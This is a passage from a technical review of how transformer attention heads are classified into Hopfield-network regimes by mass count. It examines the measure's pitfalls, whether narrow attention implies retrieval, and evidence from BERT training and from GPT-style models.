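Because the cut-offs are proportional to N, a head that always uses the same number of keys can change class as N changes. With a constant mass count of 10, for example, a head is in class IV at N = 512, class III at 128, class II at 64 and class I at 16. A head that always averages over all keys stays in class I at any length. Class IV is empty below N = 32, because N/32 is less than 1 and every query uses at least one key. On a 30-token sentence, even a head that puts all its weight on a single token is in class III.

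Very long texts cause the opposite problem. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) counted the keys that cover 90% of the weight for several retrieval heads, which are heads that find relevant information far back in a text. With a context of 64K tokens, the count was 21 for one head and 24,621 for another. The first head is in class IV and the second is in class II. But at this length class IV includes every count up to about 2,000, so a head that uses 21 keys gets the same label as one that uses nearly 2,000.

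The obvious alternative is to use fixed cut-offs. Hegazy and colleagues call a head sharp if its entropy is below 1.0 nat and broad if it is above 4.0 nats, which correspond to entropy counts of about 2.7 and 55 keys. They trained their models on sequences of 1,024 tokens. At that length, a count of 55 would be in class III, so a head they call broad can be fairly narrow on the class scale.

Another option is to divide the entropy by ln N, where N is the number of visible positions, as *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) does. The result is between 0 and 1, and a value of 0.5 corresponds to √N keys, which is about 23 of 512 or 256 of 65,536. A fixed value on this scale is a compromise between a fixed number of keys and a fixed share of them. However, the paper averages the weights over all the heads in a layer before computing the entropy, which would be unsuitable for classifying individual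 heads. Two heads that each attend to a single, different key would look like one head that uses two keys.

Hopfield theory gives little support to proportional cut-offs. The condition for a metastable state depends only logarithmically on the number of patterns outside the group, and it does not include the group's share of N. Ten near-identical keys can form the same metastable state among 100 keys or among 10,000, if the other keys are far enough away. Proportional classes are useful for measuring how much of the input a head uses, but comparisons between models with different sequence lengths also need the raw counts.

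### Padding and special tokens

The value of N can be ambiguous even for a single model. To process texts of different lengths together, programs usually fill the shorter ones with padding tokens, and a mask gives these tokens zero weight as keys. If a 40-token text is padded to 512 tokens, a head that averages all 40 real tokens has a mass count of 36. This puts the head in class III if the cut-offs are based on N = 512, but in class I if they are based on the 40 unmasked keys. For a text of 17 tokens or fewer, the cut-offs based on N = 512 put every head in class IV.

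Padding tokens can also act as queries. In a 100-token text padded to 512, about 80% of the queries are padding, so they largely determine the median unless the analysis excludes them. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads* masks both the rows and the columns of padding tokens, which removes them as queries and as keys. In GPT-style models, N also needs care because the number of visible keys changes with every query.

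Special tokens are harder to handle because the model does attend to them. BERT adds a marker at the start of its input and a separator at the end of each segment. Many GPT-style models put a large share of their attention on the first token even though it carries little meaning, a pattern called an attention sink. Cunningham and Muça Cirone show two heads of Llama-3.1-8B in which the first token receives much of the attention but contributes very little to the output.

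How much dropping the sink changes the mass count depends on whether the sink alone reaches the threshold. Suppose a sink has 92% of the weight and the other 511 keys share the rest evenly. The count is 1, which puts the head in class IV. Dropping the sink and rescaling the other weights to sum to 1 raises the count to 460, which puts the head in class I. If the sink has only 50% of the weight, dropping it raises the count from 410 to 460, and the class stays the same.

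Including the sink in the count and leaving it out both have drawbacks. A sink usually has a short value vector, so its share of the attention exaggerates its share of the output. Cunningham and Muça Cirone measured how much each token adds to a layer's output, and found that attention weights explained only 8% of the variance in this contribution for first tokens, compared with 45% for the others. This favours leaving the sink out. But when they shrank the sink's value vector towards zero, the model predicted text steadily worse, so the sink's contribution matters. They suggest that it cancels the drift that many small weights would otherwise add. Leaving the sink out therefore gives a better description of how the head treats ordinary tokens, but not of the head's full output.

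### What to report

These problems call for more than a class label. To let others check and compare a head's class, a report should give:

- the model, the texts, and which tokens served as queries
- the number of keys each query could reach, excluding padding, and the cut-offs as actual numbers
- the median mass count and the percentage of queries in each class
- the count at a second threshold, such as 0.50, and the largest weight or the participation ratio
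- the results with and without special tokens
- how much the median changes between samples of text, especially for heads near a cut-off

The last item requires resampling whole texts, because queries from the same text share their keys and are not independent. A head that always produced the half-and-half weights would have a median of 410 out of 512 keys at a threshold of 0.90, a median of 1 key at 0.50, and a largest weight of 0.50.

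## Whether narrow attention shows retrieval

The mass count describes a single pass over the keys, but the regimes of the Hopfield theory describe where repeated updates end. Ramsauer and colleagues connect the two by treating k as the size of a metastable state. Their inference has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An attention head performs one update of a modern Hopfield network, with its keys as the stored patterns.
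2. A regime is a property of the fixed point that repeated updates reach from a query.
3. The spread of the weights in one update reveals what kind of fixed point that is.
4. Therefore the spread of a head's weights reveals its regime, and narrow attention is a sign of retrieval.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so it is as reliable as they are.

### Whether a head performs a Hopfield update

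Papers often state this premise without conditions. For example, *Stochastic Attention via Langevin Dynamics on the Modern Hopfield Energy* (2026) describes each head as performing one step of gradient descent on the energy. The exact match holds more narrowly. *Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks* (2024) limits it to a single head whose projection matrices are all the identity, and *On Sparse Modern Hopfield Model* (2023) sets the query, key and value matrices to the identity when it uses the network purely to retrieve memories. A trained head has learned all three matrices. In *A Probabilistic Interpretation of Transformers*, Shim (2021) calls omitting them "deeply problematic" because they are the attention layer's only learned parameters. Shim's own theory, which treats attention as a gradient step on the log-sum-exp function, also omits them.

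A head whose values differ from its keys may have no stable fixed point. Suppose the keys are 1 and −1, their values are −1 and 1, and β = 2. Feeding the output back as the next query gives ξ_new = −tanh(2ξ). From any start other than zero, the state ends up alternating between about 0.96 and −0.96, so the head has no regime. In general, according to *In-context denoising with one-layer transformers* (Smart, Bietti and Sengupta, 2025), the update descends an energy only if its Jacobian is symmetric, which restricts how the value matrix can differ from the matrices that produce the scores. Multiples of the identity meet this requirement, but independently trained matrices generally don't.

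*Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization* (Xu, Couturier and colleagues, 2026) gives a less restrictive way to meet this condition. If each head uses one matrix for both keys and values, and reuses its query matrix to produce its output, multi-head attention becomes an exact gradient step on an energy. Language models with these layers could match ordinary Llama-style models at hundreds of millions of parameters. The constraint may therefore do little harm to performance, but standard models don't impose it.

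A defender of the classification can reply that the attention weights don't depend on the values, so one can iterate the update on the keys alone and apply the value matrix at the end. Ramsauer and colleagues derive the match this way, multiplying the finished update by W_V. The premise then holds as a statement about attention weights, but the "retrieved" item is a key, which the head never passes on to the rest of the model.

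### What happens between two updates

The second premise is a definition, so it can't be false, but it defines a regime by a process that a transformer doesn't carry out. As Dehghani points out, a transformer applies a finite stack of different layers and does not usually iterate on a single energy function until it reaches equilibrium. The other heads and the feed-forward network also change each token's vector before the next layer, which computes its keys with new matrices, so the stored patterns are different.

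Moving patterns can change where a state ends up. *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* (2026) compares a token to a ball on a hill. If the hill stands still, the ball rolls to one of two fixed points, but if the hilltop moves fast enough, the ball can stay trapped between them.

The residual connection, which adds the layer's input to its output, changes the result even when the keys stay fixed. With two keys at 0.5 and −0.5 and β = 1, plain Hopfield updates from a state of 1 give 0.23, then 0.06, and approach the keys' mean of zero. Adding each update to the current state instead gives 1.23, 1.51, 1.82, moving away from the mean. The Hopfield energy has a quadratic term that pulls the state towards zero, and the residual connection cancels this pull. Normalisation layers keep the vectors in real models from growing without limit, but they are not part of the Hopfield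 update either.

In *Energy Transformer*, Hoover, Liang and colleagues see no reason to expect an ordinary transformer to converge to a fixed point, even if all its layers shared the same weights. They designed a block that does converge. It has no separate value matrix, applies attention and the feed-forward part in parallel, and repeats until the tokens stop changing.

In *Dynamical Mean-Field Theory of Self-Attention Neural Networks*, Poc-López and Aguilera (2024) show how differently a network without such constraints can behave. They treat separate query and key matrices as a Hopfield network with asymmetric connections, for which the usual energy argument fails. Their simplified transformer has binary tokens and a context of four tokens, and takes its own outputs as its next inputs. It settled into periodic, quasi-periodic or chaotic sequences, depending on the temperature of the output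 softmax. Because each step adds a new token and so changes the keys, this result is evidence about whole models that generate text, not about a single head with fixed keys.

The defence is to treat the fixed point as hypothetical, as the point a query would reach if the keys stayed still. With fixed keys and the values set aside, the energy argument applies again, so the question of where the query would go has an answer even though the model never computes it. The alternative is to define regimes by the first output, as Alemanno did. The mass count then measures the regime more or less by definition, but the theorems about fixed points no longer support the label.

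### Whether one update reveals the fixed point

With the same two keys at ±0.5 and β = 1, a query of 20 has scores of 10 and −10, so the first update puts all but about two billionths of the weight on one key. Although the head appears to have retrieved that key, further updates move the state toward the mean, shrinking it about fourfold each time, from 0.50 to 0.12 to 0.03. The keys are at most 0.5 from the mean, so β m_max² = 0.25. This satisfies the global-averaging condition, so every query must end at the same point.

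It is just as easy to make the opposite error and mistake retrieval for averaging. With keys at 2 and −2 and a query of 0.1, the first update gives 0.39, which looks like an average of the two keys. The next two updates give 1.32 and 1.98, and the state settles close to the key at 2.

| Keys | Query | Larger weight in updates 1 to 4 | End point |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.5 | 20 | 1.00, 0.62, 0.53, 0.51 | Mean of both keys |
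| ±2 | 0.1 | 0.60, 0.83, 0.99, 1.00 | Close to one key |

Two keys are too few for the operating classes, since class IV is empty below N = 32, but the first error also occurs with a realistic number of keys. With 512 keys spaced evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, β still 1, and a query of 100, the mass count is 12 in the first update (class IV) and 448 in the second (class I).

The cause in both cases is the length of the query. A query can have any length, but after one update the state is an average of keys and can't be longer than the longest key. The first update is therefore much sharper than all the later ones if the queries are much longer than the keys, and much softer if the queries are much shorter. How the lengths of real queries and keys compare is an empirical question.

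Attention weights alone can't show whether a head retrieves a single key, because different keys can produce the same weights. Multiplying every key by ten and dividing every query by ten leaves the weights unchanged, but it turns the keys ±0.5 into ±5 and raises β m_max² from 0.25 to 25. Each key then has its own fixed point, and the query that previously converged to the mean converges to a single key.

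Adding the same number to every key doesn't change the weights either, since it shifts all of a query's scores equally. Adding 5 to the original keys gives 4.5 and 5.5. The global-averaging condition still holds, but the only fixed point is now at about 5.5, where one key has 99.6% of the weight. Two heads can therefore give identical weights for every input and still be in different regimes.

Training somewhat affects the scale. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, favours query and key matrices of similar size, and some models normalise the query and key vectors to a set length. Neither is designed to give the keys the scale that the Hopfield theory would need.

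*Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention* (2026) reports a related result for a minimal model where all the tokens move together. In this model, states with similarly concentrated attention can have very different representations.

### The defence from well-separated patterns

Ramsauer and colleagues do have an argument for stopping after one update. They prove that if a pattern x_i is well separated, a single update brings a nearby query very close to its fixed point x_i*. The update multiplies the distance to x_i* by at most

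2βN(N − 1)M² exp(−β(Δ_i − 2Md)),

where M is the length of the longest key, and d is either the distance from the query to x_i or the distance from x_i* to x_i, whichever is larger. When Δ_i is large and d is small, this factor is tiny and further updates change almost nothing. *STanHop* (2023), which builds a related Hopfield layer for predicting time series, allows several updates per layer but reports that one suffices in practice.

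The theorem requires a separated pattern and a query close to it. Since Δ_i is never more than 2M², the exponential no longer tightens the bound once the query is farther than M from the pattern. In the example with keys ±0.5 and a query of 20, the separation is 0.5 and the distance is 19.5, so the theorem allows the distance to grow by a factor of almost 200 million. The example is therefore consistent with the theorem, and it shows that narrow weights don't guarantee that the theorem's conditions are met.

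A mass count of 1 shows that the query gap, the difference between the query's largest product with a key and its next largest, is large compared with 1/β. The separation compares the keys with each other and doesn't involve the query. In the example, the query gap is 20 and the separation is 0.5.

A large query gap makes the first update land almost exactly on one key. The second update starts from that key, so its weights depend on how well the key is separated from the others. Narrow attention is therefore not enough by itself to show single-pattern retrieval, but it is good evidence if the chosen key is also well separated.

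### One step against convergence

Even when repeated updates would settle on a stored pattern, that pattern may not be the output the task requires. Smart and colleagues studied this with a task called in-context denoising. Each prompt contains clean examples from a random distribution, then a new example with noise added, and a single attention layer must estimate the clean version of the noisy example. The distribution changes with each prompt, so the layer can't memorise it. They tested points on flat subspaces, on spheres, and in clusters.

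The estimate that minimizes squared error is the average of all clean points, weighted by how likely each is to have produced the noisy one. For points on a sphere, softmax attention computes exactly this average in the limit of many examples, when the examples are the keys and values and β = 1/σ², where σ² is the noise variance. In experiments with 500 examples per prompt, layers trained from random weights came close to the optimal error, and their learned matrices were close to multiples of the identity. Such a layer takes a single gradient step on a Hopfield energy whose memories are the examples in the prompt.

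More updates can make the estimate worse. Smart and colleagues illustrate this with 20 examples on a circle of radius 1 and a noise variance of 10, so β = 0.1. Every example is within 2 of the mean, so β m_max² is at most 0.4 and there is only one fixed point. After one update, the estimate leans towards the noisy query. With further updates, it converges to the same point whatever the query was.

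The one-step label would be right here, since the weights are broad and the fixed point is an average. But the label describes the part of the output that is the same for every query, while the useful information is in the small shift from the centre that depends on the query. A typical query here has a length of about 4.6, and with many evenly spread examples its first estimate lies about 0.22 from the centre. The next update reduces that distance to about 0.01.

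*Gradient Boosting within a Single Attention Layer* (Sargolzaei, 2026) compared one step of attention with attention run to convergence on a task of retrieving stored patterns. The memory held 4, 8 or 16 random patterns of length 1, and the query was one of them with noise added. An output counted as correct if it was nearer to the original pattern than to any other. One-step attention was right 26% to 71% of the time, depending on the difficulty, while the best possible predictor would score 33% to 81%. Attention run to convergence stayed within half a percentage point of chance in all six settings, with either of two training methods. A gate trained to choose between the two outputs always chose the one-step output.

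Part of the explanation is that the best β for one update can be too low for retrieval. At the lower noise level, σ = 0.5, the best β is 4. If the 16 patterns were exactly orthogonal, a fixed point dominated by one of them would need a β of at least about 5.2, so repeated updates at β = 4 would lead to the average of all 16.

Sargolzaei concludes that the failure is structural and not a result of training, but this is doubtful for the easiest setting, with four orthogonal patterns, where a β of about 3.2 is enough. Iterating at β = 4 without any learned matrices should then do much better than chance, yet the trained version scored 25.2%. What the converged models learned probably contributed to their failure in this setting.

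### Narrow attention without matching content

"Retrieval" also suggests that a head finds an item because its content fits the query. A head that always attends to the previous token has a very low mass count, but it doesn't select that token by its content. BERT adds a position vector to each token's vector, so a head can learn to compare positions and ignore the words. Ramsauer and colleagues mention a similar possibility for their Hopfield layers, which can reproduce the filters of a convolutional network when the queries are fixed and the keys include position information.

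A simple version places the keys around a circle, each a small fixed angle past the previous one. The query matrix rotates every token's vector back by that angle, so the query for position 7 equals the key for position 6. If β is high enough, nearly all the weight falls on position 6, whatever word is there. Using the retrieved key directly as the next query keeps the state at position 6, so this is correctly classified as single-pattern retrieval under the Hopfield theory. But if the output passes through the query matrix again, as it would in a repeated transformer layer whose values carry the position, the next update moves the state to position 5 and the one after that to position 4.

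A head can have a fixed point close to one key even if its attention is purely positional. Replacing the words while keeping the positions is a direct check, because it should change where a content-matching head attends but not where a previous-token head attends.

Unrelated queries cause a similar problem. Softmax weights add up to 1, so a head attends to something even when no key is relevant. *HoReN* (2026) corrects facts in a language model by storing edits under keys. Running its Hopfield updates to convergence would draw every query into the region spanned by the stored keys, and at a large β close to the nearest key, even if the query is unrelated to every edit. The method therefore moves the query only part of the way at each step. Queries with diffuse weights then change little, while paraphrases of a stored edit still reach its key.

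### Iterating a real head

Whether the one-step label agrees with the fixed point can be tested directly on a trained head:

1. Run the model on a text and save the head's queries and keys. Some models rotate both by an angle that depends on position, and for these the test needs the rotated vectors.
2. Compute the attention weights of each query, and record the mass count and the class. This is the one-step label.
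3. Replace the query with the weighted average of the keys. Recompute the weights with the same keys, β and mask, and repeat until the state stops moving.
4. Record the mass count at the end point, and which keys hold the weight.
5. Compare the two classes over many queries and texts.

If a narrow first update leads to a fixed point at the same key, the label is correct in the theory's sense. If it leads to a broad average, the head has a large query gap but poorly separated keys. When all the queries in a text lead to the same fixed point, that point contains no information about the query, however narrow the first update was.

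The stopping rule needs care because convergence can be slow near a change of regime. In the earlier example with three keys, at β = 24, each update reduces the distance to the fixed point by only 4%, so a hundredfold reduction takes 113 updates. A test that stopped after 20 updates would record a state that had not yet converged.

The scale and origin chosen for the keys also need checking. An experimenter could repeat the test after subtracting the mean key from every key, and again after rescaling queries and keys to the same average length. Neither change affects the head's attention weights. If the end points change class, the regime depends on a choice that doesn't affect the model.

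One extra update is enough to mostly determine whether a narrow head performs retrieval. The update uses the key with the most weight as a query, to check whether that key attends mainly to itself.

No published study appears to have run this test on the heads of a pretrained model. Sargolzaei's experiment comes closest, but it used small attention models trained from scratch on synthetic patterns, and the converged versions had iterated throughout their training. Testing BERT this way would require no training, and each update would take about as much compute as one ordinary attention pass.

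## BERT: regimes by layer and during training

The available evidence on BERT's heads is a map of mass counts from single updates and doesn't include a test that iterates the heads to their fixed points. Ramsauer and colleagues produced the map in 2020 for bert-base-cased, the smaller published BERT in the version that distinguishes capital letters.

### The classification by layer

| Layers | Prominent class | Median mass count at N = 512 |
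|---|---|---|
| 1 | I | Above 256 |
| 3 to 5 | II | 65 to 256 |
| 6 to 8 | IV | 1 to 16 |
| Last layers | III | 17 to 64 |

Each row gives the class that stands out in those layers, although other heads there can belong to other classes. Ramsauer and colleagues don't name a class for layer 2, but they describe class I as abundant in the lower layers.

BERT's attention is narrowest in the middle of the network. Between layers 5 and 6, the prominent class changes from II straight to IV, so the typical head goes from at least 65 keys to at most 16. In the last layers, the typical head is broader again.

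The abstract of the same paper describes heads as averaging globally in the first layers and partially, through metastable states, in higher layers. This simpler description is compatible with the table, but "partial averaging" covers both a head in layer 4 that uses 200 keys and a head in layer 7 that uses five. Someone who read only the abstract would probably expect each layer to be narrower than the one before. A study comparing only the first and last layers of another model could then seem to replicate the BERT result without testing its most distinctive feature.

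Ramsauer and colleagues suggested that the class III heads near the output collect the information the model needs for its task, and named them the main target for improving BERT. The mass count can't test this idea because it measures how many keys a head uses, not what the corresponding values contain.

The paper refers to its appendix for other BERT models, but the only other model there is a small BERT that the team trained itself. The classification of a published BERT is therefore based on one set of weights, although the paper draws conclusions about "transformer and BERT models" in general.

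### Separator tokens and the narrow middle layers

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) give a different reading of the narrow middle layers in *What Does BERT Look At?* They recorded BERT-base's attention on 1,000 Wikipedia passages of at most 128 tokens. Each passage consisted of two consecutive paragraphs, each followed by a separator token. Uniform attention would give the two separators in a full-length passage about 1/64 of the total. In layers 6 to 10, they received more than half.

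Clark and colleagues suggest that a head attends to a separator when it has no useful function for the current token. One head in layer 8 fits this description well. For a direct object, such as "ball" in "she threw the ball", it picks out the verb with 87% accuracy, while most words that aren't nouns attend to a separator. The evidence is weaker for another explanation they considered, that separators collect a summary of each paragraph for other heads to use. If they did, a separator's own query should attend broadly over the paragraph, but these queries put more than 90% of their attention on the two separators.

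They also calculated how much BERT's prediction error would change with a small change in each attention weight. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to separators becomes high, slightly changing that attention would barely affect the error. This supports the idea that the attention does little, though the result applies only to small changes. Removing the separators from the keys would be a much larger change, since each head would have to move the weight to other tokens.

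If this reading is right, some class IV heads may be narrow because they are idle. Two separators that each get 46% of the weight give a mass count of 2, the same as two words attended to for their content. Using the median makes the problem worse for specialised heads. Direct objects are a small minority of tokens, so the layer 8 head's median count mostly describes its behaviour on other tokens.

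Attention to separators is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. As with attention sinks, a head that attends heavily to separators falls in class IV only if its typical query gives them about 90% of the weight or concentrates most of the remainder on a few other tokens. Heavy attention to separators also continues to layer 10, whereas class IV is most common in layers 6 to 8.

A recount without the separators could distinguish between the two explanations. If the middle-layer heads stayed in class IV, their narrowness would not be due to the separators.

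### Which findings recur in other measurements

Independent studies that apply the mass count to encoders are hard to find, so most comparisons must use entropy or descriptions of individual heads.

The finding that early layers attend broadly has the most support. Clark and colleagues found very broad heads in the lower layers, especially the first. These heads typically give no word more than 10% of their attention, so their output is close to an unordered average of the sentence. A head with no weight above 10% needs at least nine keys to reach 90%, so this description alone would allow class III at N = 128. The measurement therefore agrees in direction with Ramsauer and colleagues' result but doesn't confirm the class. Both results also seem to come from the same model, since Clark and colleagues mention the uncased version only as a check on their separator results.

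*What are you sinking?* (2025) found a similar result in a second encoder, XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model of the same family as BERT. On 500 texts, attention entropy fell by 1.02 between the first layer and the last. If the entropies are in nats, the effective number of keys (the exponential of the entropy) in the last layer is a little over a third of that in the first. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) found uniform heads mainly in the lower layers of Gemma-3-4B, so GPT-style models may share the pattern.

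Even in BERT, some heads in the early layers attend narrowly. Clark and colleagues counted nine heads that, on average, put more than half of their attention on either the previous token or the next one. Six of the nine are in the first four layers, including one in layer 1.

The evidence for narrow attention in the middle layers is weaker. Ballout et al. (2023), in *Opening the Black Box*, examined a 12-layer pre-trained language model on a task that did not involve language. The lowest attention entropies were mostly in layers 6 to 11, and layer 6 had the lowest average on both of the short sequences they analysed. A longer sequence showed a similar pattern. Three sequences are a very small sample, and the unusual task may have affected the attention, but the sharp narrowing near layer 6 is close to where Ramsauer and colleagues found it.

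The evidence for renewed broadening in the last layers comes only from bert-base-cased. In the model that Ballout et al. studied, layer 10 was still among the narrowest, apparently because it selected the answer to each part of the problem. The XLM-RoBERTa result compares only the two ends of the network, so it is consistent with a minimum in the middle but doesn't show one.

Clark and colleagues found that in the last layer, the marker at the start of the input attends very broadly, with an entropy of 3.89 nats, equivalent to about 49 keys. BERT uses this marker's final vector to judge whether the second passage follows the first, so a broad average makes sense there. The marker supplies only one query per input, so it has almost no influence on a median over all tokens. Its broad attention therefore doesn't confirm that whole heads in the last layers belong to class III, and it can't explain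 why they do.

The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that BERT's deeper layers consistently give a large share of attention to special tokens (the separators and the start marker), whatever the query. It cites early diagnostic studies for this, so it adds little independent evidence.

### The switch during training

Ramsauer and colleagues trained a BERT-small and tracked its mass counts to see how the classes develop. The model had 12 layers with four heads each and vectors of 256 components. Each head therefore had 64 components, as in the base model, so β is again 1/8. The model trained on 128-token sequences from English Wikipedia and a large collection of books for 1.45 million steps, which took about four days on one graphics processor.

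At the start of training, the heads averaged over most of the sequence. This is expected, because an untrained head's small random matrices make all query-key products nearly zero, so the softmax gives nearly equal weights. Most heads later attended to fewer tokens, but the majority in the first layers continued to average over most of the sequence.

In the middle layers, many heads moved to class IV after about 9,000 to 10,000 steps, less than 1% of the way through training. At the same time, the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts hidden words, had its second large drop. The attention of class IV heads barely changed after that, while heads in the last layers kept learning steadily.

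The run therefore reproduces the narrow middle layers in a second model, with the same method and the same team. It also shows that the narrowness appears early in training, though the exact timing comes from one run. The heads narrowed as the loss fell, but this timing doesn't show whether one change caused the other. The narrowing may have improved the predictions, or both may have followed from something else the model learned.

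### What the softmax Jacobian can tell

A head that stops changing may have found a useful pattern, or it may have lost the ability to learn. Ramsauer and colleagues investigated the second possibility with the Jacobian of the softmax,

J_s = β(diag(p) − ppᵀ),

where p again contains the attention weights. This matrix describes how the weights respond to small changes in the query-key products. In an ordinary head, the training signal can reach the query and key matrices only through J_s. If J_s is zero for some token, that token contributes nothing to their learning.

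For each token, they calculated the Frobenius norm of J_s, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. They plotted the distribution of these norms for each head over the first 20,000 steps.

If m keys share the weight equally, the entries of diag(p) − ppᵀ for those keys are (1/m)(1 − 1/m) on the diagonal and −1/m² off the diagonal. Their squares sum to (m − 1)/m², so the norm of J_s is β√(m − 1)/m. The norm is zero for one key, largest for two, and then falls slowly as m grows. The table gives some values for a sequence of 128 tokens.

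| Attention weights | Mass count | Class | Norm of J_s, divided by β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal on all 128 keys | 116 | I | 0.09 |
| Equal on 32 keys | 29 | II | 0.17 |
| Equal on 8 keys | 8 | III | 0.33 |
| Equal on 2 keys | 2 | IV | 0.50 |
| 0.99 on one key, the rest spread evenly | 1 | IV | 0.01 |

Ramsauer and colleagues report that small metastable states had the largest gradients, which agrees with the fourth row. A class IV head that divides its weight between two or three keys is thus more responsive to training than a head that averages over all keys. But in the last row, one key has nearly all the weight and almost no gradient gets through. Class IV includes both cases, so one can't tell from the label whether a head can still learn.

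A large J_s doesn't guarantee fast learning either. The gradient of the query matrix also depends on how different the attended keys are and on how much moving weight between them would reduce the loss. If two keys are identical, changing the query can't shift weight from one to the other, whatever the norm of J_s. The class IV heads may have stayed the same because no change would have improved the predictions. Recording the full gradients of each head's matrices, along with the share of queries that put more than 99% of their weight on one key, would help to show why they didn't change.

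### Whether early narrowing is useful or harmful

Ramsauer and colleagues left open whether the switch at 9,000 to 10,000 steps serves a function or is an artefact that might do harm. In the closest later experiment, *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) interfered with attention during BERT's training.

They trained the uncased base model from three random starting points, with sequences of 512 tokens, and analysed the first 300,000 steps. They measured how often a word attends most to a word it is directly linked to grammatically, as a verb is to its object. This score rose abruptly in all three runs, during a steep drop in the loss between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Soon afterwards, the models became much better at telling grammatical from ungrammatical sentences.

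To test whether the attention pattern mattered, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss that penalised or rewarded attention between grammatically linked words:

- A penalty throughout training made the model worse and prevented the later improvement in grammar.
- A reward throughout training helped at first but led to a worse model later.
- A penalty for only the first 3,000 steps gave a better model than ordinary training at 100,000 steps, although the advantage was no longer significant after longer training.
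- A penalty that continued beyond about 6,000 steps damaged performance and kept grammatical attention from developing properly later.

Grammatical attention is therefore necessary for some of what BERT learns, but acquiring it very early seems to interfere with learning something else useful. Chen and colleagues found that the penalised model had its own drop in loss at about 6,000 steps, which suggests it was learning a different strategy.

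This only partly answers the question about class IV. A head that follows grammatical links is usually narrow, but so is one that attends to the previous token or to a separator. The penalty also depended on which words received attention, not how many, so a head could satisfy it by moving all its weight to an unrelated word without changing its mass count.

The two drops in the loss may also be different events. The BERT-small run used 16,384 tokens per training step (128 sequences of 128 tokens), while Chen and colleagues used 131,072. BERT-small had processed about 160 million tokens by step 10,000, and Chen and colleagues' model had processed about 2.6 billion by step 20,000, roughly 16 times as many.

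Small theoretical models help explain why a head might narrow abruptly. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) analysed a single attention layer that learns to copy tokens. As the amount of training data increases, softmax attention jumps discontinuously to the copying pattern. Linear attention, which omits the softmax, changes more gently at first and then approaches the pattern smoothly. Experiments with an ordinary training method confirmed the transition. The theory covers the amount of data, not the number of training steps, so it can't predict when BERT's heads should switch.

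The timing may depend partly on chance. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), small models had to learn which few input positions mattered for each output. Their heads went from nearly uniform attention to the correct pattern as the loss fell sharply, but the order and timing of these jumps varied with the random starting point. Chen and colleagues found much more consistent timing across their three BERT runs, so real text may make the timing more predictable.

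To test directly whether early narrowing helps or harms, one could train several BERT-small models from different starting points and penalise low entropy in the middle-layer heads for the first 10,000 steps. If these models ended with a lower loss than ordinary ones, early narrowing would be harmful. If they ended with a higher loss, or if the heads narrowed as soon as the penalty stopped and the loss then dropped, narrowing would probably be useful.

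## GPT-style models: regimes when attention only looks back

In a GPT-style model, or decoder, the first token can attend to only one key, while the 512th can attend to 512. Ramsauer and colleagues compared every mass count with the same N, which works for BERT because each query can attend to the whole text. In a decoder, a low count can mean either that the head is selective or that the query comes early in the text.

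### Counting only the visible keys

If a GPT-style head averages its whole past evenly, each of the t visible keys at position t gets a weight of 1/t, so the mass count is 0.9t, rounded up. In a 512-token text, the counts run from 1 to 461, with a median near 231. Class I begins above 256, so the fixed cut-offs put this head in class II, although no GPT-style head could attend more broadly. A BERT head that averages the whole text evenly has a count of 461 for every query, which puts it in class I.

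The correction divides each count by the number of keys its query can attend to, then takes the median of these shares. The cut-offs become 1/2, 1/8 and 1/32. The averaging head has a share of about 0.90 at almost every position, so it belongs to class I however long the text is. The table compares the two methods for four simple heads in a 512-token text.

| What the head does | Median count | Class from count | Median share | Class from share |
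|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages all visible keys | 231 | II | 0.90 | I |
| Averages the last 64 keys | 58 | III | 0.23 | II |
| Averages the last 11 keys | 10 | IV | 0.04 | III |
| Attends to the previous token | 1 | IV | 0.004 | IV |

Three of the four heads move to a broader class because the typical query in this text can attend to only about 256 keys, not 512. A fairer comparison with BERT at N = 512 would run the decoder on longer texts and use only the queries near position 512.

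Very short texts remain a problem because queries with fewer than 32 available keys still cannot be in class IV. Such queries make up 6% of a 512-token text but more than half of a 60-token prompt, and no head can be in class IV on a prompt that short.

The divisor also has to match the layer. Gemma-2-27B, one of the models examined in *DisSparse* (Nazaraliyev, Sadredini and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026), alternates between layers that attend to the whole past and layers that attend to only the last 4,096 tokens. Beyond position 4,096, a count from a windowed layer should be divided by 4,096. Entropy needs a similar adjustment, and *Counting on Thinking* (2026) rescales it by the visible context.

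### Breadth by layer

No published study appears to have sorted the heads of GPT-2 or any later decoder into the Hopfield classes. The evidence about these heads is indirect and comes from entropies and key counts that researchers collected for other purposes, often to find computation they could skip.

*Sparse Growing Transformer* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed entropy maps. They cover Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, each with 28 layers of 16 heads, and Llama-3.2-1B, with 16 layers of 32 heads. The inputs were 100 examples from each of 11 task sets, including mathematics, programming and questions about long documents. Average input length ranged from 78 to 3,760 tokens across the sets. For each head, the team measured the attention entropy of only the final token's query and divided it by ln N. The final token can attend to the whole input, so the number of visible keys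 is not an issue, but one query per text may not be typical of the head.

In all three models, average entropy drops sharply over the first layers. It then rises gradually and declines through the middle layers, rises again in the deep layers, and falls just before the output. The sequence was the same on all 11 sets of tasks. Attention starts broad, as in BERT, and the late rise is a little like BERT's return to class III but doesn't last to the final layer. BERT's abrupt narrowing halfway through has no clear counterpart in these models.

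The two Qwen3 models also have very similar head-by-head maps, while Llama's map is different. Chen and colleagues conclude that the pattern is closely related to the number of layers and heads, which the two Qwen3 models share. But the heads in a layer have no natural order, since renumbering them along with their matrices leaves the model unchanged. Having the same number of heads therefore can't explain why the head at a given index would be broad in both models. Something else they share, perhaps in how they were trained, must contribute.

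Few heads were extreme on every task. In Qwen3-0.6B, only 4 of the 448 heads had a rescaled entropy above 0.5 on every task, and all four are in the first two layers. Only 3, in layers 4, 25 and 28, stayed below 0.06 on every task. A value of 0.5 corresponds to about 9 keys out of 78, or 61 out of 3,760, so even a "high-entropy" head may attend to less than 2% of a long text. A value of 0.06 corresponds to fewer than two keys at either length.

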